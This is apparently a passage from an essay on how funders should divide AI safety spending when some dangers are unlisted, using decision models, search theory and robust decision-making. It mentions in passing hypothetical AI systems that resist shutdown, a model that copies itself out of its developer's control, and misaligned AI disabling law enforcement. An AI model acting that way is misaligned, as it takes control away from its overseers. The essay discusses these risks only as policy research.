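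Comparing different kinds of source reduces the problem of copying, but the sources can still neglect the same risks. Rao and colleagues compared developers' documentation with the repository and with a database of real incidents. Developers concentrated on technical faults and researchers on effects on society, yet both paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common in the incident records. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out that incident databases depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported cases and overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Subdomain* analysis of laws and policy documents, AI welfare and interactions between AI systems were among the least covered subjects, as they are in the research lists.

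Other errors make the estimate too high. If two lists describe the same risk in different words and nobody notices, the measured overlap is too small and the estimated total too large. The same happens if authors avoid subjects that others have covered. New technology also creates new risks, so a later list may differ from an earlier one even if the earlier one was complete at the time. For lists of AI risks, copying and differences in visibility are probably larger problems than these, but nobody has measured the net effect.

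### A count does not measure importance

Even a perfect count of the problems that every list has missed would not show how much risk each one adds, which is what people setting priorities most need to know. Suppose the count were exactly five. Current priorities could stay much as they are if each problem added 0.01 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, but not if one of them added 10 points.

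Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make a similar point about software. Ten bugs in an obscure menu affect fewer people than one bug on the sign-in screen, so they estimate how many users will encounter a new bug instead of how many bugs remain. Their estimate is useful for everyday faults but much less useful for catastrophes because, like the estimates of how often chatbots give harmful answers, it leaves out severity.

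### How to get a better estimate

Funders could get more useful data by commissioning lists for this purpose. They could ask several groups with different backgrounds, such as engineers, historians, insurers and military planners, to write down the dangers they foresee before reading anyone else's list. Other people could then match the entries at a level of detail the groups had agreed in advance. If each list contained many serious problems that the others lacked, that would be strong evidence of a large gap. If the lists mostly agreed, the gap could still be large, because the groups might share the same blind spots.

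AI models could easily write more such lists, but they have learned from the existing ones. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses Chao's formula in a study of prompts, states that its estimates cover what its own sampling process has not yet found, not what no process could find. A thousand lists from one model would therefore mostly show how many more items that model could produce.

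It would also help to record a list of priorities today and compare it in two years with the problems the field then considers most serious. Independent reviewers could judge how many of the new priorities were missing from the old list, how many were described there too vaguely to be useful, and how many concerned technology that did not yet exist. Repeating this every two years would show how often important problems turn up late, without relying on examples picked in hindsight.

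## Models of dividing effort when some problems are unlisted

Funders have to decide how much to spend looking for dangers that are missing from every list of problems, though nobody knows how large those dangers are. Simple models can show what that decision depends on. The numbers in the examples are invented unless a source is named.

### Diminishing returns

An extra million dollars usually does less good in a field that has already had a billion than in one that has had very little, because people tend to solve the easier problems first. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a *law of logarithmic returns*. In a field with many different problems, each doubling of total resources brings roughly the same benefit. If people have spent *R* so far,

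benefit = *k* × ln *R* + a constant

marginal value = *k* / *R*

Here *k* combines how important the field is with how easily money turns into progress. If two fields have the same *k* and one has had ten times as much money, the next dollar does ten times as much good in the field that has had less.

The law holds if costs are spread evenly across several orders of magnitude and expensive problems are no more valuable than cheap ones. Suppose ten problems cost between $1 million and $10 million each, and another ten cost between $10 million and $100 million each. Solving the second ten takes about ten times as much money and brings the same benefit.

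A single problem of unknown difficulty behaves similarly. If the cost of solving it is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between $1 million and $1 billion, every doubling of spending in that range adds ten percentage points to the chance of a solution. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* also recommends accounting for past failure, because the more people have already spent without success, the harder the problem probably is.

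The law is only approximate. In one of Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet models, people work on 100 problems in parallel, each 5% harder than the last. Under the law, doubling total resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units should halve the marginal value, but in this model it falls by a factor of only 1.4. With 200 problems, it falls by a factor of 1.9. The law is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field, and it fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, which may well be true of AI safety.

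For some work, past spending hardly affects how much additional spending achieves. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away a huge pile of rubbish, where each load costs about the same. Checking test environments one by one for internet connections is probably similar.

Dickens uses diminishing returns to argue for work on how AI will affect animals. He supposes an 80% chance that an AI aligned with human values would be good for animals, which leaves a 20% chance of a bad outcome. Work on this problem gets much less than 20% as much funding as AI safety. If cost-effectiveness falls in proportion to the amount invested, an extra dollar does more good there than in AI safety.

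Suppose work on animals gets $5 for every $95 spent on the rest of AI safety. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar does more good spent on animals if the ratio of their *k* to the other *k* is above 5/95, or about 0.05. Dickens's 20% is a probability, and it would put the ratio at 0.2, well above that threshold, only under strong assumptions. The bad outcome for animals would have to be as bad as the catastrophe that AI safety work tries to prevent, that catastrophe would have to be otherwise certain, and money would have to be equally effective in both fields.

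If the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is 25%, the chance of an aligned AI that is bad for animals is 0.75 × 0.2, or 15%. If both outcomes are equally bad, the ratio is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6, and the argument is stronger than before. If the outcome for animals is a tenth as bad as the catastrophe, the ratio is 0.06, and the argument barely works. It fails if money also achieves half as much for animals. It might, because one of Dickens's main proposals is to use current training methods to make models friendlier to animals, and he doesn't expect those methods to work on superintelligent AI. Low funding is a good reason to look closely at this work, but the case for it depends on how much someone values animals and what the money can achieve.

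For an unlisted problem, *R* is zero, so the formula gives an infinite marginal value. This is absurd because nobody can spend money on a problem they haven't named. They can only spend it on searching for such problems or on protection that works whatever the danger turns out to be.

### Dangers that must all be avoided

Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe from a known danger and, independently, a 20% chance from an unlisted one. Humanity has to avoid both, so the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

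| Change | Known risk | Unlisted risk | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 20% | 72% |
| Halve the known risk | 5% | 20% | 76% |
| Remove the known risk | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Halve the unlisted risk | 10% | 10% | 81% |

If the known risk is 10% and the unlisted risk is 20%, halving the unlisted risk raises the chance of survival by 9 percentage points, while removing the known risk completely raises it by 8. Each point of known risk removed adds only 0.8 points because the unlisted danger still causes a catastrophe in a fifth of cases. If the unlisted risk were 50%, each point of known risk removed would add only 0.5 points, and halving the unlisted risk would add 22.5.

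A large unknown gap therefore makes searching for unlisted problems more valuable and work on known problems less valuable, but the loss in value is modest unless the gap is enormous. If the risk from unlisted problems is 20%, work on known problems keeps four-fifths of its value, so suspecting that something is missing is a poor reason to abandon it.

The second effect depends on whether a search can find the danger. If it can't, searching has no benefit, however large the danger is. To match the benefit of halving the known risk, a search and the work that follows would have to remove about 22% of the unlisted risk.

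The two dangers may also be connected. If the known danger would strike only in cases where the unlisted one would strike too, the chance of survival is 80%, and removing the known danger does not raise it. But if a race between companies drives both dangers, slowing the race might halve both risks and raise the chance of survival from 72% to 85.5%.

### General measures and layered defences

Some measures can help even if nobody has identified the danger. The ability to shut down AI systems quickly could help against many kinds of failure, just as good backups make a power grid safer whatever causes the fault.

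Suppose a general measure stops a quarter of catastrophes from each source. The known risk falls to 7.5% and the unlisted risk to 15%, so the chance of survival is 78.6%, compared with 76% from a specific fix that halves the known risk. The general measure would still do better if it stopped a quarter of known catastrophes and at least 11% of unlisted ones. It might stop fewer if the danger is unlisted because it is hard to notice, since operators will not shut down a system that seems to be working well.

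Developers can also combine several safeguards so that a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, which is worse than the single technique's 1%.

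Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit. In the last column of this table, each layer still fails 10% of the time, but there is a 2% chance of a situation that defeats every layer at once:

| Number of layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a 2% shared weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.0% |

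After the second layer, adding more layers of the same kind hardly helps. A third layer that fails half the time but does not share the others' weakness would cut the chance of total failure from 2.7% to 1.3%. Dung and Mai likewise argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same situations as the rest.

They compared seven alignment techniques, including human feedback, debate and interpretability-based methods, with seven ways the techniques might fail, including developers rejecting a safer system because it performs less well and a sudden jump in AI abilities. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though the overlap varies. The analysis was theoretical, so it cannot provide a figure for the second column of percentages.

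Some techniques may also be hard to combine. Debate, for example, assumes that a system learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, while current models acquire most of their abilities before alignment training. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some methods in reserve. If today's training started to produce systems that resist shutdown, developers could switch to a method less likely to cause this. A reserve could also help with problems that nobody has foreseen.

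### What a search is worth

The *value of information* is how much better people can expect to do if they learn something before they choose. Information that could not change their choice has no value in this sense.

In a simple example, a funder has one research team, and the best project the funder knows of for the team would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.08 percentage points. Before assigning the team, the funder can spend $2 million on a search for unlisted dangers. That money would cut the risk by 0.02 points if spent on other known work. The search has a 20% chance of finding a serious problem, and if it finds one, there is a 50% chance that people could act on it in time. If they could, the team would cut the risk by 0.40 points by working on it.

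The chance of a usable find is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, and such a find would improve on the known project by 0.32 points. The value of information is therefore 0.032 points. Subtracting the 0.02 points lost to searching leaves a net gain of 0.012. The search is worthwhile as long as the chance of a usable find is above 0.02/0.32, or 6.25%.

This assumes the funder can tell whether there is still time to act. If it can't, the team will sometimes work on a problem it is too late to solve, and the net gain falls to 0.004 points.

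Funders usually have several places to search, so they also need to decide where to start and when to stop. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves a general version of this problem. A searcher faces closed boxes, each with a known opening cost and known chances of various rewards. She can open as many as she likes but can keep only the best reward.

Weitzman gives each box a *reservation price*, the guaranteed reward that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She should open boxes in order from the highest reservation price to the lowest, and stop once she has found a reward higher than the reservation price of every remaining box.

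His main example is a company that can research two cheaper ways of making a product but will use only one:

| Technology | Cost of research | Time | Possible savings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha | 15 | One period | 100 or 55, equally likely |
| Omega | 20 | Two periods | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing |

With interest at 10% per period, alpha is worth 55.5 on its own and omega only 19.7. The company should still research omega first, because that plan is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. Omega also has the higher reservation price, about 58 compared with about 56 for alpha. If omega succeeds, the company can skip alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. A project that will probably fail can therefore be worth researching early.

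When a box contains either a reward *R*, with probability *p*, or nothing, and there is no delay, the formula is simple:

reservation price = *R* − cost / *p*

For the funder, the reservation price is 0.40 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.20 points. That is higher than the 0.08 from the known project, so the funder should search. If the search fails and the next best place to look has only a 5% chance of a usable find, its reservation price is zero, and the funder should stop searching and assign the team to the known project.

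Weitzman's rule suits a funder with one team because the team can take on only one project. It suits a whole field less well because a field has to deal with every serious danger. After finding one problem, the field should keep searching wherever the expected benefit outweighs the effort, provided it has people to work on what it finds.

The rule also assumes that the boxes are independent, although finding one missed danger may suggest where others are. Weitzman lists this assumption among the model's limits, along with fixed deadlines and uncertain costs. He also notes that the model can include a chance that opening a box causes a catastrophe and ends the search. That could matter if researchers had to build a dangerous system to study it.

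The largest difficulty is that funders don't know the probabilities. Auster and Che (2025), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, study a searcher who has no idea how likely each box is to contain a prize and wants to limit how much she could regret her decision. If there are many similar boxes, she may not search at all, even when she expects one of them to contain the prize, because she doesn't know where to start.

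For example, suppose a prize of 100 is certain to be in one of several identical boxes, and each costs 10 to open. With five boxes, finding the prize costs 30 on average. With 20 boxes, it costs 105, so the search isn't worth starting. A clue that narrowed the 20 boxes to five would make it worth starting. Auster and Che suggest that recommendations can help people search by narrowing the options in this way. Near misses in deployed systems could give funders similar clues about where to look for unlisted dangers.

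### Time pressure and cheaper search

The chance of acting in time depends on how fast AI is improving. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI.

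The estimate depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analyses of the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the analyses include other developers' models. Infobae adds that the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

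To see what faster progress would do to the funder's search, suppose dangerous systems would arrive in six years at the old pace. Fixing a newly found problem could take any time up to 12 years, with every length equally likely. If the time left shrinks in proportion to the speed of progress, the results are:

| Speed of progress | Years left | Chance of acting in time | Net gain from the search, in percentage points |
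| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old pace | 6.0 | 50% | +0.012 |
| 1.3 times | 4.6 | 38% | +0.005 |
| 2 times | 3.0 | 25% | −0.004 |
| 3 times | 2.0 | 17% | −0.009 |

The search is worthwhile at the bottom of METR's range but not at 2 times. However, linking METR's figure to the years left is an assumption, because METR measured one company's progress on certain tasks, not the time until AI becomes dangerous.

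AI can also reduce the effort that searching takes. If it halved that effort, the net gain at twice the old pace would be +0.006 points. If it also halved the time needed to fix the problem, the gain would rise to +0.022 points, more than at the old pace. The gain therefore depends on whether AI speeds up safety work as much as it speeds up everything else.

METR found the acceleration on well-defined tasks, so it may not extend to looking for a problem that nobody has described, which is a very poorly defined task. AI may help more with known problems. That would make the team's existing project more valuable, so a search would also have to be more valuable to justify taking effort away from it.

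*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) describes another effect of time pressure. If returns are logarithmic, the value of extra work on a problem is inversely proportional to the total work people will do on it before they need a solution. If a short deadline halves that total, each extra year of work raises the chance of success by twice as much. Cotton-Barratt concluded that people might be investing too little in scenarios where AI arrives soon, even though most people then thought these scenarios unlikely.

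His model and the table lead to different conclusions because his model lets a larger team make up for a short deadline, while the table assumes that adding people doesn't make a fix faster. The table's assumption is more realistic for something like an international treaty. A short deadline therefore favours problems that extra people can solve quickly. It is also a reason to do any search now rather than later.

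### Problems that research alone will not solve

A search may find a problem that researchers can explain but cannot fix. Gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence to AI, is a likely example, because stopping it would require people to change laws or win public support, and the researchers who found the problem may not know how to do that.

Dickens's case for advocacy also rests partly on the need to get results adopted. He thinks many policymakers would support a law on AI risk but would not draft one themselves, so somebody has to bring them a finished bill.

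The funder can include this in the calculation by splitting the chance of acting in time into the chance that researchers find a solution in time and the chance that anyone would then adopt it. Suppose these are 60% and 20%. The combined chance is 12%, and the search has a net value of −0.012 points. Even if researchers were certain to find a solution, the search would not be worthwhile. If campaigners could instead raise the chance of adoption to 60%, the combined chance would be 36% and the search would be worth +0.003 points, before the cost of the campaign. A funder who pays for a search should therefore also keep some money for putting the results into practice.

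Dickens sets aside problems that alignment would not solve, such as the welfare of digital minds. He argues that there is little need to work on them now if advanced AI can help solve them later, and little hope of solving them in time if decisions become permanent before it can help. Early work would matter most if there were enough time to solve these problems but not enough to wait for AI's help, which he thinks is too specific a case to be likely. He leans towards slowing AI down instead, though he is quite uncertain.

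This dilemma is overstated. Early work doesn't need a good chance of success if the problem is large enough. In the funder's example, a 6.25% chance of a usable find was enough. Early work could also make AI more likely to help later, for instance by showing which decisions people should keep reversible.

Still, his preference for slowing down affects what a search is worth. Someone who would campaign for a slowdown whatever the search found would not change their plans because of it. The search would be valuable mainly if its findings persuaded others, such as a government that would slow AI development only after seeing a specific danger.

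### Inputs nobody can supply

Funders can estimate some of the numbers in these models. They know what a search would cost, they can roughly count the people working on known problems, and they can ask engineers how long similar fixes have taken. But nobody can give a reliable figure for:

- the size of the unlisted risk, which the methods for estimating unseen problems do not provide;
- the chance that a search will find a serious danger;
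- the chance that different safeguards share a weakness that nobody has noticed;
- the time left before people need a solution.

Informed people's guesses at such numbers can be very far apart. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for three ratios that determine whether extra work is more valuable for AI that arrives within 20 years or for AI that arrives later:

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
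| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that AI comes soon, relative to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work if AI comes soon, relative to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work on the problem if AI comes later, relative to soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

Multiplying the medians makes work on the early scenario 3.3 times as valuable as work on the later one. Multiplying the lowest estimates gives 0.12, and the highest 153. When Cotton-Barratt used a different model, which assumed that work done today attracts more work in future, the medians made work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one.

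Even the near future is hard to forecast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The best division of a budget can depend almost entirely on one of these unknown numbers. Suppose a funder has ten equal grants to make and faces the same 10% known risk and 20% unlisted risk as before. Each grant for known work removes a tenth of the remaining known risk. Each grant for searching, including work on whatever it finds, removes some share of the remaining unlisted risk:

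| Unlisted risk removed by each search grant | Best number of search grants | Survival with no search grants | Survival with two search grants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 7 | 77.2% | 78.4% |
| 2% | 2 | 77.2% | 77.3% |
| 1% | 0 | 77.2% | 76.9% |

The best number of search grants ranges from none to seven across the rows, and nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. But some mistakes reduce the chance of survival more than others. Compared with making no search grants, making two raises that chance by 1.2 points in the top row and lowers it by 0.3 in the bottom one. If those were the only two possibilities, spending nothing on searching would make sense only if the funder thought the bottom row was more than four times as likely as the top one.

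## Rules for choosing without agreed probabilities

A funder who can't settle on probabilities still has to decide what to fund. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this, and the rules lead to different choices even in a small example.

Suppose a funder can spend a budget on alignment research, a campaign to slow AI development, or a search for dangers nobody has listed. Alignment may turn out to be easy or hard, or the main danger may be an unlisted one. The invented scores below show how much good the whole budget would do, with doing nothing scored as 0.

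| Strategy | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | Main danger is unlisted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment research | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Slowing development | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Searching for gaps | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Alignment research does a little harm in the last world because it reassures leaders while the real danger goes unnoticed. Slowing development does a little harm if alignment is easy, for example by letting careless developers take the lead.

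### What each rule recommends

Two advisers disagree about the probabilities of the three worlds. An optimist gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in the order of the table, and a pessimist gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The next table compares the strategies and adds an even split between alignment research and slowing, assuming that half the budget has half the effect.

| Strategy | Expected value (optimist) | Expected value (pessimist) | Worst score | Largest regret |
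| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment research | 2.1 | 1.0 | −1 | 4 |
| Slowing development | 1.1 | 2.4 | −1 | 5 |
| Searching for gaps | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1 | 3 |
| Even split of the first two | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

A strategy's *regret* in a given world is how much lower it scores than the best strategy for that world. If alignment is easy, slowing development scores −1 and the best strategy, alignment research, scores 4, so slowing development has a regret of 5.

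A funder who maximises expected value chooses alignment research if they use the optimist's probabilities and slowing if they use the pessimist's. If they average the two sets of probabilities, slowing ranks first and searching ranks last.

The maximality rule ranks one option above another only if it does better under both sets of probabilities. It therefore ranks all three strategies above doing nothing, but none of them above another. It does rank the even split above searching, although neither of the two strategies the split combines beats searching under both sets alone. Thornley's argument about random mixtures works in the same way.

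The worst-case rule, or *maximin*, picks the strategy with the highest worst score, in this case searching. *Minimax regret* picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. Among the three single strategies, that is also searching, with a largest regret of 3, but the even split does better, with 2.5.

If the funder can divide the money in any proportions, both rules spread it over all three strategies. Putting about 31% into alignment research, 19% into slowing and 50% into searching guarantees a score of 1.56 in every world. Shares of about 47%, 28% and 25% limit the largest regret to 2.16.

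Each rule has a serious drawback. The worst-case rule would still rank searching above alignment research even if alignment research scored 400 instead of 4 when alignment is easy. If searching were not available, the rule would rank doing nothing above putting the whole budget into either of the other options.

Adding an option nobody would choose can change which strategy minimax regret selects. Suppose someone proposes a reckless project that scores 8 if alignment is easy and −10 otherwise. The largest regret for searching rises from 3 to 7, while the largest regret for alignment research stays at 4, so minimax regret now selects alignment research over searching. This is awkward in a field where funders have probably overlooked some strategies. Expected value has neither problem, but it requires the probabilities that the advisers can't agree on.

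### Robust decision-making

Researchers at RAND developed *robust decision-making* for cases where the people involved do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to results or how likely future events are. This is what they mean by *deep uncertainty*. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe the method as running the usual analysis backward. It starts with a plan instead of a forecast:

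1. The people making the decision list their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They look for the combinations of assumptions under which the plan fails.
4. The group changes the plan to deal with those failures, or compares it with alternatives, and repeats the process.

In 2007 RAND used this method to help a Californian water agency re-examine a long-term plan that had ignored climate change. The plan missed its cost target in about 120 of 200 cases. Its main weakness was a combination of three conditions that each did little damage alone: less rain, less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and larger climate effects on imported water than the agency expected.

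The method also helped in a dispute over whether renewing federal terrorism insurance would save American taxpayers money. Two government agencies had estimated that renewal would cost money, but they assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND tried every level of compensation and found that the insurance saved money at almost any level above zero. Estimates of whether AI safety work backfires depend on a similar guess about how others will respond.

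Applied to the funder's table, this approach shows that alignment research has a higher expected value than slowing development exactly when the chance that alignment is easy is above 37.5%, whatever the chances of the other two worlds. The two advisers' disagreement over this choice is therefore about how likely alignment is to be easy. For this choice, at least, they could stop arguing about unlisted dangers and look for evidence on how hard alignment is.

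A count of successes is harder to interpret. Analysts chose the range of assumptions, so a strategy that fails in 120 of 200 cases does not necessarily have a 60% chance of failure. The ranking of strategies also depends on what score counts as success. If the funder wants a score of at least 1, searching succeeds in all three worlds and the other two strategies succeed in two each. If the funder wants at least 2, slowing succeeds in two worlds and the others in one each.

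### Has anyone used it for AI policy?

At least one study has applied such rules to AI's economic effects. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), from RAND, tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures. All the best packages strongly encouraged improvements to processes that firms had already automated. But the study scored packages only on income growth and inequality, so a package could count as robust even if it made loss of control more likely.

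There are proposals to apply these methods to catastrophic risk, but apparently no full studies. A series called *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* introduced the methods to AI governance researchers. In 2026 *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposed software that would let think tanks test their policies against tens of thousands of possible futures. The futures might differ in whether China blockades Taiwan, whether the island's chip factories survive, and how the American and Dutch governments respond. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance.

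The proposal notes that shared software could make think tanks less robust as a group. Several organisations with different plans already offer some protection, because one may have prepared for a shock that surprises the rest. If they all used versions of one model, they could all miss whatever it left out.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a method that does not need a computer model, in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file plans stating what they would do in specified emergencies. One example is an AI model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself further, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Participants might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised.

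With this registry, people who disagree about how likely an emergency is can still agree on what each of them would do. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which uncertainty about a dangerous threshold made people stop contributing, even though they wanted to avoid crossing it. A registry could reduce uncertainty about other people's plans. It would not directly help with an emergency nobody had thought to include, though agreed contacts and procedures might still be useful.

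One way to test a policy with less work is to write a plausible scenario in which it helps, as AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends. Making developers liable for damage, for instance, may work if the main danger is misuse, but it won't work if misaligned AI removes the people who would enforce the law. Writing the scenario can expose flaws in the explanation of how a policy would help, but one favourable scenario is weak evidence that the policy would help in others.

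In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND's Jackson (2026) considers four futures between abundance and cataclysm and argues that resilience is a good hedge across them. The argument is sensible and agrees with the earlier case for general measures. But it rests on reasoning about four scenarios rather than thousands of model runs, and all four assume that AI brings large benefits.

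The main obstacle to a full study is step 2. The water agency's analysts could model rainfall and aquifers, but nobody has a comparable model of how an interpretability grant changes the chance of an AI catastrophe. Running a poor model ten thousand times would mostly show what its designers had assumed. The method would probably work better on a narrower question, such as whether a reporting law would still produce useful reports if companies tried to evade it.

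### When spreading effort makes sense

Uncertainty alone does not imply that a field should spread its resources across several strategies, though people often say it does. If each extra dollar does as much good as the last, a funder who maximises expected value should put everything into the strategy with the highest expected value, even if it is only slightly ahead and could easily be the wrong choice.

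Diminishing returns change this. Under the logarithmic law described earlier, the best share for each strategy is proportional to its *k*. If the expected values in the table stand in for *k*, the best divisions are:

| Strategy | Optimist's division | Pessimist's division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment research | 46% | 20% |
| Slowing development | 24% | 48% |
| Searching for gaps | 30% | 32% |

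Both advisers would fund all three strategies. They nearly agree about searching, although neither ranks it first. Each adviser uses a single set of probabilities, so these results do not depend on any special rule for deep uncertainty.

However, it applies to the field's whole budget, not to each donor's. A small donor should usually give everything to the strategy whose funding is furthest below its ideal share. Splitting the donation in the ideal proportions would send some of the money to strategies that already have too much.

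Limiting regret is another reason to spread effort, and the economist Charles Manski has defended it for public policy in general. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), he imagines a fatal disease, "x-pox", that infects a whole community. One of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half survive. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either choice.

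Charles Manski's *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (2009) showed that minimax regret leads to dividing a population among treatments in a large class of planning problems. His *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025) still focused on this rule.

The x-pox example is less persuasive for a global catastrophe, because everyone shares the same outcome. Suppose one of two AI strategies would cut the risk by 10 percentage points with full funding, the other would do nothing, and each is equally likely to be the useful one. Splitting the budget cuts the risk by 5 points for certain. Backing one at random cuts it by 10 points or nothing, which averages 5. The overall chance of catastrophe is the same either way, so someone who cares only about whether it happens has no reason to prefer the split. In the x-pox case, splitting guarantees that some people survive, but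 here it guarantees only that the funder avoids the larger mistake.

Manski adds that the case for splitting becomes stronger if the disease arrives in two waves, because doctors can learn from the first. AI safety funders can also learn from early results, but mostly about the early steps in a theory of change. For example, they can fund three ways of detecting deception and drop the two that fail in tests, but they can't wait to see which of three strategies prevented a catastrophe.

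Some people go further and recommend equal shares. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises work by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal on investment. If all the options are highly ambiguous, and about equally so, dividing money evenly among them comes close to maximising the lowest expected value the investor might face. The post uses this to argue against paralysis, since doing nothing is just one option among many and deserves only an equal share.

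Equal shares depend heavily on how someone lists the options. A funder who treats alignment research, slowing and searching as three options gives alignment a third of the money, but splitting alignment into five research agendas raises its share to five-sevenths. The argument for equal shares also requires options of similar ambiguity, but the effects of some AI safety strategies are much better understood than those of others.

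Spreading effort can waste it if work has little effect below a certain size. If two campaigns for an international treaty each need $10 million to achieve anything, a funder with $10 million should pick one. Two strategies can also undermine each other, as when one grant pays for a campaign against AI companies and another depends on those companies' cooperation.

### Krakovna's portfolio

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that research teams should work from different assumptions because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. A portfolio would make it more likely that at least some of the assumptions were right.

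One of these assumptions was about how closely future systems would resemble current ones. Researchers could learn a lot by testing existing systems if the resemblance was strong, but they needed more theory if it was weak. Krakovna noted that researchers in industry generally assumed more similarity than those at MIRI. She considered MIRI's work controversial but useful for the portfolio, because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions.

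She also listed assumptions that she thought too few people were exploring. One was that general AI would consist of many separately trained parts, which could then check one another. For grantmakers, she mentioned filtering proposals for quality and then choosing among the good ones by lottery, which would reduce the influence of grantmakers' shared tastes.

Her argument is still a good reason to cover different assumptions. But it only accounts for wrong guesses that lead to useless research, while many later arguments are about research that does harm. One of her examples was early work on human feedback, which taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, and people still disagree about whether that line of work lowered the risk. Adding another team to a portfolio makes it more likely that somebody is right, but that team's work could also do harm.

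### Dividing money among worldviews

Funders may disagree about values as well as facts. Open Philanthropy has long practised *worldview diversification*, which means giving substantial amounts to each of several outlooks it finds plausible, such as those that prioritise people alive today, give great weight to animals, or focus on the distant future. Staff can then compare grants within an outlook without first agreeing on how much a chicken's welfare counts relative to a human's.

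Dividing a budget in this way is a fair compromise when people with different views share control of it. If the optimist and the pessimist each control half of the funder's budget, they produce the even split. The optimist values this split at 1.6, compared with 2.1 if the optimist controlled the whole budget and 1.1 if the pessimist did. With diminishing returns, both would rather divide the budget than toss a coin for all of it.

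They might do even better by cooperating. Suppose a resilience project has an expected value of 1.8 for the optimist and 2.0 for the pessimist. Both prefer it to the even split, which they value at 1.6 and 1.7 respectively. But neither would fund it with their own half, because each rates another project higher. People who divide a budget by worldview should therefore look for projects that are everyone's second choice before they split the money.

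Dividing resources among worldviews does not settle how large each share should be, and it can protect a weak view from criticism. If a worldview keeps its share whatever the evidence, its supporters have little reason to check whether they are wrong.

### Keeping options open

A funder may also be able to wait. If it first learned which of the three worlds it was in, the expected value of its choice would be 3.8 for the optimist and 3.7 for the pessimist, compared with 2.1 and 2.4 from choosing now. Both would wait even if the delay lost up to 35% of what the budget could achieve, assuming that the answer arrives and is reliable.

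The water agency's example shows how much flexibility can help. The agency considered keeping the same plan but checking every five years whether the gap between supply and demand had grown too large, and acting if it had. This reduced the number of failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency eventually combined regular checks with more recycling and more storage of surplus water, which brought the number down to 25.

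An AI law could work similarly, with stricter rules taking effect when models reach a certain ability. But it is hard to choose a sign that appears early enough. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling* warns that if everyone involved keeps information secret for as long as possible, the sign may appear only when it is already time to act. If a government learns about a dangerous model on the day it escapes, plans prepared in advance are of little use.

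Flexible rules can also become weaker. Anthropic has a provision for lowering its safeguards if a competitor goes without them. Mengesha notes that this is a conditional commitment of the kind the paper recommends, but that it relaxes precautions instead of improving the response to an emergency.

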